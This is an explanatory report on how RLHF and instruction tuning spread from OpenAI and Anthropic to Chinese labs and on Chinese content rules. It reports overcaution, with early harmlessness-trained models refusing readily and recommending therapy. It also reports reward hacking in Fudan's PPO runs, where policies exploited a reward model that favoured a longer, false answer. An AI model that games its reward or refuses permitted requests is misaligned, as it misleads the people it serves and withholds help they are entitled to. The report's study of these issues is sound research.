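FLAN and T0 are collections of standard language tasks, such as classifying a review or answering a question about a passage, rewritten as instructions. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on roughly a million examples from each. The FLAN version won only 30% of comparisons with the SFT model, and the T0 version 27%, even though the SFT model was trained on fewer than 13,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to a mismatch between these tasks and what customers wanted. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made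 up about 57%.

The 73% win rate over SFT is the most direct measure of what the reward model and reinforcement learning added. But the two models did not have equal budgets, because the RLHF model benefited from rankings for 33,207 prompts as well as the example answers. The win rate also depends on the judges, and contractors who had supplied training data did much of the evaluation. However, a separate group who had supplied none preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The result did not depend much on the style of the prompts either, since InstructGPT also won on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3.

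### Truthfulness, toxicity and the alignment tax

On tasks that required the model to stick to a supplied text, GPT-3 made up information in 41% of its answers and InstructGPT in 21%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, according to the paper's introduction. The results section describes the same gains as small but significant, and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3.

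When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request there was no clear difference, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3 did. OpenAI had told contractors to put helpfulness first when judging answers for training, so the models learned to follow users' requests, including harmful ones. On two tests of social bias, the InstructGPT models were no better than GPT-3.

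RLHF also had some odd side effects. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. The researchers thought this came partly from their instructions to contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts.

The loss of ability on other tasks is called the alignment tax. Without the pretraining term, the models did worse than GPT-3 on tests that included SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and translation from French to English. With the term, they lost much less and overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but still trailed it on the other three. Labellers liked the answers about as much either way. Raising β alone did not work, because it greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the reading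 scores.

Ouyang and colleagues cared about the alignment tax partly for safety reasons. If aligning a model makes it less capable, developers have a motive to leave it unaligned. A method with a low alignment tax also appeals to companies that want a better product, whatever they think about safety.

The method also needed little computing power. Training GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day). For the largest model, SFT took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of GPT-3's total. These figures leave out the contractors' work. OpenAI concluded that, for its customers' tasks, training on human preferences was a better investment than a model 100 times larger.

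### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic published their own version in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on conversations without SFT on example answers, which showed that written demonstrations were not essential to the recipe. They started instead from a model trained to behave as if its prompt always contained sample dialogues with a good assistant, which they considered closer to prompting than to a separate training stage.

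Anthropic's researchers put more work into the reward model, which they call a preference model. Before fitting it to their workers' judgements, they trained it on other data to distinguish better text from worse, a stage called preference-model pretraining. Askell, Bai and colleagues had described this stage in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021).

The workers, most of them from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, chatted with the models and saw two replies at each turn. In one task, they asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. Anthropic mostly let them decide what "helpful", "honest" and "harmful" meant, and the workers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time.

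| Where the replies came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The starting model, with a preference model picking the best of (usually) 16 replies | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, replaced about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | None |

Anthropic called the last stage online training. Preference models were less reliable on very good replies because they had been trained on so few, so the researchers used their latest policy to produce more, collected new judgements and retrained both the preference model and the policy. This is closer to the batches that Ziegler and colleagues recommended than to the continuous system that team had struggled with. To test online training, Bai and colleagues trained two policies on equal amounts of data, one using only the first row of the table and the other an even mix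 of all three rows. Workers clearly preferred the second policy, but some of its advantage may have come from the workers' judgement, which the researchers thought had probably improved over the project.

Workers collecting the harmlessness data always picked the worse reply, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid but few good answers to harmful requests. A policy could easily learn to score well by refusing. Some early versions recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Anthropic reduced the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (2022) started from models trained only to be helpful and used an AI system instead of human workers to judge harmlessness.

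Bai and colleagues also disagreed with OpenAI about the alignment tax. Their small models did worse on standard tests after RLHF, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better when the prompt contained no worked examples and equally well when it did. The researchers added no pretraining term, and their KL penalty was so small that they thought it might be unnecessary. RLHF even improved the programming scores of models they had first trained on code. But Anthropic tested only one of OpenAI's four problem areas, HellaSwag, so its results cannot show that large models escape the losses OpenAI found in reading comprehension and translation.

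Bai and colleagues at Anthropic released their helpfulness comparisons with the paper and promised to release the harmlessness comparisons later. OpenAI had already published 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, but these covered one narrow task. Anthropic's data came from open-ended conversations with an assistant, so a developer with no labellers could use it to fit a reward model for a chatbot.

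### What OpenAI disclosed about ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Thompson's *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (2022) reports that it gained a million users in five days, citing a tweet, and 100 million in two months. How much of this success is due to RLHF is still in dispute.

OpenAI (2022) said that it trained ChatGPT with RLHF, using the same methods as for InstructGPT but with "slight differences in the data collection setup". Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data into dialogues and combined it with these conversations for SFT. For the reward model, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked out replies at random, generated alternatives and had trainers rank them. OpenAI then applied PPO and repeated the process several times (The Decoder, *ChatGPT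 is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*). The underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training in early 2022.

A developer who had read the InstructGPT paper could have followed every step of this description but would have had to guess the quantities. OpenAI did not give the number of conversations or rankings, the size of the chatbot or its reward model, or the weight of the KL penalty. It also did not say whether it had kept the pretraining term or how much of the trainers' writing came from the model's suggestions.

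The name InstructGPT did not reliably indicate how OpenAI trained its commercial models. Some outside researchers assumed that text-davinci-002 was trained with RLHF, but OpenAI later disclosed that it had used only supervised training, on contractors' answers and on model outputs rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI trained the successor model, text-davinci-003, with PPO. It published no comparison between ChatGPT and a version trained with SFT alone, so outsiders could not measure what the preference training added.

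## What Chinese labs took from this work, and what they used it for

Chinese developers were fairly open about where their training methods came from. Alibaba, Baichuan and Zhipu each published a paper on how they trained their early chat models, and all three papers cite OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What the papers acknowledge

Alibaba's paper is the most explicit about its sources. In *Qwen Technical Report*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) state that their reinforcement learning follows the InstructGPT paper and the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. They also credit InstructGPT with inspiring the natural conversations that their annotators wrote for SFT. Like OpenAI, they train on ordinary text during reinforcement learning to limit the alignment tax. They took preference-model pretraining from Anthropic and did it on a large pool of comparisons. They also named their two private comparison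 sets, "Helpful-base" and "Helpful-online", after Anthropic's. The first holds answers from Qwen before RLHF and the second includes answers from Qwen after it, much as Anthropic had divided its own data.

The team then tested the reward model on comparisons that Anthropic and OpenAI had released. After the pretraining stage, it picked the answer people preferred in 76.5% of Anthropic's base comparisons but in only 62.7% of Alibaba's. General comparison data had given the model a good start, but Alibaba still had to pay its own annotators. Further training on their comparisons raised the model's accuracy on Alibaba's data to 74.8% and lowered it on Anthropic's to 74.0%.

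*Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes two chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The reward model uses InstructGPT's loss. For SFT, annotators labelled prompts as helpful or harmless, following "key principles similar to Claude", Anthropic's assistant. The paper cites a conversation with Claude for these principles, although it cites Anthropic's papers elsewhere. Baichuan therefore seems to have borrowed from the product as well as the research.

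Zhipu's paper *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes InstructGPT's procedure as the standard paradigm for later work, and ChatGLM as a service trained similarly to ChatGPT.

### What was public and what was missing

By the middle of 2023, anyone could read how the method worked, and some of the data was free to download.

| | Public | What Chinese developers had to supply |
|---|---|---|
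| Method | The three steps, the comparison loss and the training objective | Software that could run it on large models |
| Comparisons | OpenAI's 64,832 on summaries and about 169,000 from Anthropic, in English | Comparisons of Chinese answers, such as 39,000 at Fudan University and 221,866 at Zhipu |
| Settings | InstructGPT's and some of Anthropic's | Settings that suited their own models |
| Labelling instructions | Some of OpenAI's for its research models | Their own guidelines, such as Zhipu's warning against mixing Chinese and English |

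Yang and colleagues found that answers from open datasets and other companies' models did not make their reward model more accurate, so they trained it only on answers from Baichuan 2.

Published settings did not carry over well either. OpenAI had given the KL penalty a weight of 0.02 and Anthropic 0.001. Alibaba settled on 0.04, while Baichuan began at 0.2 and lowered the weight to 0.005 during training. The right weight depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, so these numbers are not strictly comparable, and a lab could not simply copy another's.

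### Fudan's search for a stable recipe

The best evidence of what the published papers left out is *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023). Most of the team worked at Fudan University in Shanghai, and a few at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. In July 2023, sixteen months after the InstructGPT paper, they wrote that stable RLHF training was still a puzzle. They knew the method from the literature, but found that training runs often failed, and they thought the cost of failure was deterring other researchers from trying.

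PPO is difficult partly because it needs four models at once. These are the policy, the reward model, a frozen copy of the SFT model for measuring the KL penalty, and a value model, or critic, that estimates how much reward the policy can expect. When the Fudan team ran ordinary PPO, the run appeared to be succeeding because the reward rose and the training loss settled, but human judges and GPT-4 did not find a matching improvement in the answers. The policy had learned patterns that the reward model scored too highly, which is the over-optimisation that Stiennon and colleagues had measured in 2020.

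The reward model was easy to fool. When one test question asked who Zou Kai was, it scored the worse of two answers much higher. The better answer correctly identified him as an Olympic gymnast born in Sichuan in 1988. The worse one was longer, gave a false birthplace and birth date, and wrongly placed him at the 2000 Olympics, when he was twelve.

Zheng and colleagues looked for warning signs that would not require a person to read the answers. They found that a collapsing policy writes longer answers, becomes more certain of its wording and moves sharply away from the SFT model. They then used these signs to test possible remedies on a model with 7 billion parameters:

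- Dividing the rewards by their recent spread made little difference.
- Putting the rewards on a standard scale and cutting off extreme values kept training stable for a while, but the same collapse seemed likely in longer runs.
- A KL penalty on every token, with a weight of 0.05, allowed long and stable training.
- Starting PPO from a model without SFT badly damaged its language.
- Training the value model for a time before changing the policy made the early stages smoother.

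The Fudan team's finding on the KL penalty conflicts with that of Anthropic's researchers, who had thought the penalty might be unnecessary. Both may be right, since Anthropic's largest model was about seven times the size of Fudan's. The Fudan team combined the fixes that worked into a version of PPO called PPO-max, which ran for 10,000 steps without collapsing.

Safety researchers had published enough to explain the method, but getting it to run reliably took a good deal of trial and error, and many of the remedies came from ordinary reinforcement learning research, including work on games. The team trained its English reward model on 160,000 of Anthropic's comparisons and hired annotators for the Chinese one. It then released its code and both reward models, which gave later developers an easier start.

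Zheng and colleagues said they released their implementation partly because there were no open-source ones. This was an exaggeration, at least by the end of the year. Hou and colleagues mention several public implementations from 2023, though they judged them too slow to train all the parameters of a large model.

### What Zhipu solved for itself

Hou and colleagues built their training software from scratch. Applying PPO to a model with 32 billion parameters took at least eight servers, each with eight high-end Nvidia chips, for two or three days. They also report three problems with the training. The reward model favoured long answers, so they balanced the data so that the longer answer was preferred only half the time. Its scores varied greatly between kinds of task, so they subtracted the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. RLHF also made the model forget things. After SFT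 it introduced itself as ChatGLM, but after RLHF it called itself "an AI assistant", and it sometimes produced invalid JSON, a data format that other software has to read. Continued training on a small number of human-written examples reduced the forgetting.

The abstract calls the challenges unprecedented, but OpenAI's researchers had already encountered at least two of them, length bias and forgetting. Zhipu's remedy for forgetting closely resembles OpenAI's. Still, knowing that someone else has met a problem is not the same as having a fix that works in a commercial service, and the papers leave little doubt that Zhipu did its own engineering.

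### What a citation can prove

A citation shows that a paper's authors knew of an earlier work. It is stronger evidence of borrowing when the resemblance is specific, as it often is here. It is no coincidence that Alibaba and Baichuan used the same loss, or that Alibaba used Anthropic's names for its datasets.

It is harder to tell how the labs learned these methods. Meta had published its own account of RLHF with Llama 2 in July 2023, and both Baichuan and Zhipu compare their reward models with Meta's, so they may have learned some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's methods through Meta. Citations of the 2017 paper are even weaker evidence of direct influence, since researchers customarily cite the origin of a method, and a developer can train a chatbot without having read the paper's experiments on simulated robots.

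A missing citation is also weak evidence that a lab worked independently. Baichuan trained its value model for 20 steps before changing the policy, and Alibaba did so for 50. The Fudan team had recommended this two months earlier, but Yang and colleagues at Baichuan do not cite the Fudan paper. They may have read it, or they may have had the same problem and found the same solution.

The Chinese labs' citations of this research don't show that they needed it. A lab that has a published method has little reason to look for another, so the papers aren't evidence of what these companies would have done without one.

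### Safe RLHF at Peking University

Researchers at Peking University adopted the purpose of this work as well as its method. Anthropic had found that training for harmlessness can make a model too ready to refuse. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) attributes part of this problem to asking annotators for a single verdict on which response is better. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer, so an annotator must decide which standard to apply before choosing between them.

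They therefore asked annotators to rank answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and to mark each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Annotators agreed with each other on 69% of the helpfulness judgements and 67% of the safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

A reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model C learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The labels set the zero point of the cost scale, so that a harmful answer should have a positive cost and a harmless one a negative cost. Training then looks for the policy that does best on the following problem:

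maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, E is an average over prompts and answers, and d is a margin that the developer can raise to make the limit stricter. In practice the algorithm minimises

−E[R(x, y)] + λ(E[C(x, y)] + d)

and adjusts λ, which is never negative, as it goes along. If λ is 2, an answer with one extra point of cost has to earn two extra points of reward to be worth giving. When the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm counts for more. When the policy is within the limit, λ falls and training can concentrate on helpfulness. Dai and colleagues compared this with seven fixed weights, and none of them handled the trade-off as well.

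The researchers applied three rounds of training to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original. However, Alpaca was a weak baseline for safety, and the tests covered only single questions, not longer conversations. The researchers first wanted every answer to meet the limit on harm, but this was too hard to enforce, so they limited the average instead. The model can therefore meet the limit even if a few of its answers are very harmful.

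Other researchers have since built on Safe RLHF and tried to close that gap. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a 2025 method that replaces the average with a limit that holds with high probability. The paper also proposes a way to make the trade-off while the model is answering, without retraining it.

Many of its first prompts came from public collections, including Anthropic's. The labelling scheme comes from *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset from the same group with more than 300,000 labelled question-and-answer pairs. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) reports that BeaverTails was created using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) lists the scheme's 14 categories, most of which would be familiar to an American developer. They include child abuse, self-harm, privacy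 violation, terrorism, and "Controversial Topics and Politics".

### Baichuan 2's safety procedure

The Peking University group also took part in Baichuan 2, a commercial project. Seven of its authors were from the university, and at least five of those seven also worked on Safe RLHF.

Baichuan's safety work began before any preference training. Yang and colleagues removed violent, pornographic and hateful material from the base model's training text. They also collected several million web pages in Chinese and English from hundreds of sites they considered reputable, and made these pages appear more often in training. The pages covered subjects such as law, policy, vulnerable groups and traditional virtues.

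For the chat models, ten experts with experience in internet security wrote the first safety prompts. The project distinguished six types of attack and more than 100 categories of safety values. The team wrote answers using relevant passages from the pretraining text, producing about 1,000 examples. The experts then directed 50 outsourced annotators, who produced 200,000 attack prompts to provoke the model into bad answers. The team used these prompts to generate answers at different levels of safety. It first used DPO, which trains on comparisons without a reward model, to fix particular weaknesses with little data, and then PPO with a reward model that combined helpfulness and harmlessness.

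Yang and colleagues report that this made the models much more harmless and hardly affected their helpfulness, but they give no overall figure for either change. They do give scores on their own safety test, which was inspired by BeaverTails. Annotators wrote 1,400 prompts in seven categories, and the team used a model to expand them to 70,000.

| Chat model | Score on sensitive topics | Lowest score in the other six categories |
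|---|---|---|
| Baichuan 2-13B | 87.1% | 98.1% |
| Baichuan 2-7B | 78.2% | 96.0% |
| ChatGLM 2-6B | 61.8% | 96.4% |
| Vicuna 13B | 61.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.4% | 97.3% |
| Chinese Alpaca 2-13B | 53.2% | 85.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.9% | 95.2% |

Most of the models did about equally well on insults, discrimination, health, privacy and illegal or unethical requests. Baichuan's larger model beat Meta's Llama 2 of the same size by 34 points on sensitive topics, but by at most about one point in any other category. Yang and colleagues' sensitive topics include racial hatred, international politics, legal loopholes and relations between humans and AI. One of their example questions is "Do you support hegemonism?", a term Chinese officials often use for American foreign policy. Baichuan wrote the test and decided what counted as a safe answer, so the gap mostly reflects how closely each model's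 answers matched Baichuan's standard.

### What Chinese rules require of answers

Baichuan had a legal reason to care about such questions. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, issued in July 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and take steps against discrimination. They prohibit content that is violent or obscene, incites people to overthrow the socialist system, or endangers national security. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, report it and correct the model, for example by further training.

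China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, then published a technical standard in February 2024, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Providers were to assess themselves against it when they registered a service with the authorities. Some of the 31 risks it names are common concerns in other countries, such as bias and the disclosure of personal information, while others concern how a model answers questions about China's political system and history. The Chinese word translated as "safety" in the title, *anquan*, can also mean "security", which makes it easy to treat the two kinds of risk as one subject.

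The standard requires a provider whose monitoring finds a safety problem in the output to deal with it promptly and improve the model through "targeted instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning". Annotators must have separate rules for judging how well an answer works and how safe it is, and the safety rules must cover all 31 risks. Safe RLHF makes a similar separation, though the standard cites no source for it. Other clauses require providers to guide the model towards "positive" content and to bring its answers closer to common scientific knowledge and mainstream opinion.

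Baichuan, Alibaba's cloud division, Zhipu, Tsinghua and Fudan are listed among the organisations that drafted these rules, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. One of the main drafters, Qiu Xipeng, has the same name as an author of the Fudan paper on PPO.

### The problem Christiano had in mind

Christiano saw learning from simple comparisons as a first step towards overseeing systems more capable than the people judging them. Safe RLHF, Baichuan 2 and the Chinese standard mostly treat harm as something a trained annotator with a list of categories can recognise by reading the answer. Improving the list does not help when the annotator cannot tell whether the answer is right.

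Some of the Chinese documents touch on the larger problem. Hou and colleagues observe that as models improve, it becomes harder and more expensive to find people who can write good example answers, and judging an answer is easier than writing one. This is close to Christiano's reasoning, but they use it as a practical argument for collecting comparisons and do not ask what happens when judging becomes too hard as well. Zheng and colleagues cite OpenAI's view that safety should progress faster relative to capability. TC260 tells providers to pay attention to long-term risks and be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. That warning is in the general provisions, while the detailed requirements for training data and models deal with content, accuracy, copyright and privacy.

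The difference is between product teams and the researchers who began the work, not between China and the West. The InstructGPT paper is also mainly about giving customers better answers, and it measures safety by falsehoods, toxic language and bias. The Chinese papers discussed here are about products, so they cannot show how much Chinese research there is on overseeing very capable systems.

### Safer models or better control of content?

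One can argue that spreading RLHF also spread safety. In China, the low alignment tax seems to have had the effect Ouyang and colleagues hoped for. Companies adopted RLHF because it made better assistants, and the same tools then reduced the help their models gave to people planning violence or fraud. The effect can be large. When human judges compared versions of the Fudan team's English model on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, they preferred the RLHF version in 62% of cases and the SFT version in 5%.

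RLHF gives more developers control over what their models say, and whoever writes the labelling instructions decides what that control is for. If annotators mark both a recipe for poison and a frank answer about Chinese history as unsafe, a reward model learns to penalise them in the same way. The Fudan team lists "political sensitivity", along with privacy and toxic prompts, among the areas where RLHF improved its models. Zhipu's annotators had to consider whether an answer was harmful or toxic, and whether it might "provoke controversy".

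Both descriptions are accurate, and the Chinese papers report the two kinds of improvement together, so readers can't separate them. The reply is weaker if it means that RLHF made political control possible, because the Chinese standard also calls for keyword lists, filtered training data, separate classifiers and a set of questions that the model should refuse to answer, none of which needs a reward model. Preference training adds the ability to give an acceptable answer in fluent prose instead of blocking one, as a filter does, and the user may not notice that anything is missing.

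RLHF may have been more valuable to Chinese companies than its effect on quality alone would suggest, because a company that wanted to offer a chatbot to the public had to show the authorities that the chatbot's answers were acceptable. RLHF was one of the few known ways to change a model's answers across thousands of topics without making it useless. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on carefully chosen answers was another, and it was much easier to run.

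## First step: example answers, written or copied

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model in the same way as the text-prediction stage, by raising the probability of the token that comes next in the text, but it uses conversations in which an assistant answers well instead of web pages and books. In 2023 a developer could pay people to write the answers, or generate tens of thousands of them with another company's model for a few hundred dollars.

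### A conversation as training text

A language model reads a conversation as one continuous string, so the developer has to mark who is speaking. Bai and colleagues at Alibaba trace one of the earliest formats to Anthropic, which put the word "human" or "assistant" before each turn. A base model learns this format easily, but both words also occur in ordinary text, where they don't mark a new speaker. Alibaba therefore used ChatML, a format from OpenAI whose special markers never appear in the text-prediction stage.

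Alibaba's example is a greeting, written as a string with three parts. Each part consists of a start marker, a role, some text and an end marker. The first part has the role "system" and the instruction "You are a helpful assistant." The second has the role "user" and the message "Hello!" The third has the role "assistant" and the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" When someone uses the finished model, the software supplies everything before the reply, and the model writes the reply and the final end marker.

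During training the model reads the whole string, but the loss counts only the assistant's words:

loss = −Σ mₜ ln π(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is the token at position t, and π is the probability the model assigns to it given all the earlier tokens. The mask mₜ is 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for the system's and the user's. Without the mask, the model would also be trained to write users' questions. Developers usually count the end marker as one of the assistant's tokens so that the model learns to stop.

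Suppose that after "How can I", the model gives "help" a probability of 60% and "assist" 20%. The example continues with "assist", which adds −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, to the loss. Training then makes "assist" more likely and "help" less likely, although either would have made a good reply. Over thousands of varied examples, the effects of many such arbitrary word choices cancel out, and the model learns what the examples have in common, such as answering the question in a certain tone and then stopping.

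### How much data the labs used

| Model | Size of the SFT set | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 12,725 prompts | Contractors |
| Qwen (2023) | Not published | Alibaba's annotators |
| Baichuan 2 (2023) | More than 100,000 examples | Not published |
| Qwen2 (2024) | More than 500,000 examples | Mostly Qwen models |

Alibaba reported that Qwen's SFT run lasted 4,000 steps, each with 128 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. That is at most about a billion tokens, compared with 3 trillion in the text-prediction stage of the largest model. The peak learning rate was also 150 times lower than in that stage, so each step changed the model much less.

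At Baichuan, Yang and colleagues had an experienced annotator check a sample from every batch of crowd workers' labels, and they rejected batches that fell short. OpenAI's researchers had recommended such checks in 2019, after careless labelling spoiled their summaries.

A year later, Alibaba relied much less on human writers. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Qwen models of several sizes answered each instruction and annotators ranked the answers. The best answer became an SFT example, and the ranking also supplied preference comparisons. For mathematics, the team kept solutions that reached the right result, and for programming it ran the code against tests. Few annotators could write good fiction, so the team took literary works from the public domain and had a model write instructions that each work might have answered.

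By then SFT was no longer cleanly separate from the other stages of training. Human preferences determined the answers in some of the examples, and written principles, an idea the team took from Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, guided others. SFT also overlapped with the text-prediction stage, because Alibaba had been mixing instruction data into that stage since the first Qwen. A Qwen "base" model has therefore already seen many instructions with good answers.

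### Instruction tuning before ChatGPT

Training on instructions has its own history, much of it unrelated to safety. Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google wanted language models to do unfamiliar tasks without worked examples in the prompt. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), they took 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, and wrote about ten templates for each to turn its entries into instructions. They then fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model, each time leaving out one type of task and testing the model on it.

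The resulting model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had examples in the prompt. FLAN had not been trained on the types of task it was tested on, so it had learned something about following instructions in general. But in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, the same training lowered scores on unfamiliar tasks.

BigScience, an open collaboration that Hugging Face coordinated, reported a similar result a month later. For *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), Sanh, Webson and colleagues had volunteers write around 2,000 prompts for more than 170 datasets. Their T0 model, with 11 billion parameters, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets.

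This work reached China before ChatGPT existed. Zhipu and Tsinghua's *GLM-130B* (2022) cites both FLAN and T0, and describes a base model for which instruction datasets made up 5% of the text-prediction training. So at least one Chinese lab was already teaching models to follow instructions, without taking the idea from safety research. Bai and colleagues cite *GLM-130B* as a reason for putting instructions into Qwen's early training.

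FLAN and T0 could follow instructions, but they made poor assistants. Their example answers were often a single label or a short phrase, because that is what the datasets contained. InstructGPT's contractors wrote full answers to the kinds of requests customers made, which is partly why a much smaller set of examples worked better than FLAN's or T0's on customers' prompts. Bai and colleagues at Alibaba also moved away from FLAN's approach, which they treat as the conventional one. They left data in prompt templates out of Qwen's SFT set because it might limit the model.

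Google and BigScience developed instruction tuning to improve performance, while the open-ended, conversational version came largely from OpenAI's alignment researchers. Paying people to write good answers is a fairly obvious idea, though. OpenAI had a model trained this way in use by early 2021, before FLAN or T0 appeared.

### Copying a chatbot

Writing the examples is the expensive part. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model could do most of this writing. The researchers wrote 175 tasks by hand and showed a few at a time to GPT-3, which produced new instructions and then answers to them. After filtering out near-duplicates, they had about 52,000 instructions, and they fine-tuned GPT-3 on its own output.

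The data was poor: in a sample of 200 examples, only 54% had a sensible instruction, a suitable input and a correct answer. Even so, the model's score on unfamiliar tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9, compared with 40.8 for OpenAI's first commercial instruction model. The score measured how closely the model's answers matched reference answers. The version of GPT-3 that generated the example answers was a base model, so no human preferences had shaped them.

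In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford made Alpaca by fine-tuning the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples generated with text-davinci-003, a model OpenAI had trained with PPO. The data cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. Five of the researchers compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written them. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

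Vicuna, released the same month by a Berkeley-led group, was trained on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. GPT-4 scored its answers to 80 questions at about 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost around $300.

Chinese developers were doing the same things at the same time, and they were open about it:

- Fudan University put a chatbot called MOSS online in February 2023. Its developers published more than a million conversations, about half of them Chinese, that they had generated with text-davinci-003 for its training.
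- A team at the property company Beike built BELLE by applying the Alpaca method to Chinese, and eventually trained on up to 2 million instructions. More data kept improving open-ended writing but did little for mathematics or code.
- Chinese Alpaca gave LLaMA a larger Chinese vocabulary and more Chinese text before fine-tuning it on machine-written answers.

Alibaba used the method with its own model as the teacher. To train Qwen to use software tools, Bai and colleagues gave it a few examples, had it generate more, used rules and human checks to remove bad ones, and retrained the model. After several rounds, they had about 2,000 examples.

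### Style or ability?

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley, tested the claim that copying ChatGPT for a few hundred dollars could produce a model 90% as good as ChatGPT. If that were true, Chinese labs would hardly have needed RLHF. The researchers fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, then evaluated them in two ways.

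Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and programming, imitation closed little or none of the gap between the base model and ChatGPT, and more imitation sometimes made answers less accurate. The imitation models had learned to write confident, well-organised answers, which the raters found hard to distinguish from correct ones. A larger base model helped much more than extra data from ChatGPT.

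Baichuan's benchmark results for other companies' models offer a rough check. All three of the 13-billion-parameter models below began as the same base model.

| Test | LLaMA-13B (base) | Vicuna-13B | Chinese-Alpaca-Plus-13B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 46.3 | 52.0 | 43.9 | 68.5 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 28.5 | 32.8 | 38.8 | 51.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.6 | 28.1 | 12.0 | 57.8 |
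| HumanEval (programming) | 15.2 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 52.4 |

Vicuna closed about a quarter of the gap to GPT-3.5 on MMLU and about a fifth on the next two tests, more than one would expect from the Berkeley study. It solved only two more of the 164 programming problems than the base model. Chinese Alpaca gained ten points on Chinese exams but lost almost nine in mathematics, and its gains may be due as much to the additional Chinese text as to the copied answers.

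Gudibande and colleagues found an exception when they trained on ChatGPT's answers to one narrow kind of factual question instead of on general conversation: the imitation model closed much of the gap on that task. Imitation also worked for reasoning in *DeepSeek-R1*, where Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned smaller models on answers from DeepSeek's own reasoning model, including the long working before each answer. The resulting models outperformed the ordinary chat versions of the same models. Imitating chat logs is therefore a poor way to acquire general ability, but imitation can transfer a particular skill when the examples contain the steps.

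### A thousand examples, or three

LIMA instead tested how few examples an assistant needs. Zhou, Liu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. They used no answers from chatbots, taking 750 questions and answers from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and preparing the other 250 by hand.

On 300 test prompts, people judged LIMA's answer at least as good as text-davinci-003's 65% of the time, Google's Bard's 58% of the time, and GPT-4's 43% of the time. LIMA also beat a version of Alpaca trained from the same base model on 52 times as many examples. In tests on a smaller model, adding more examples of the same kind brought no improvement, but more varied prompts and better answers did.

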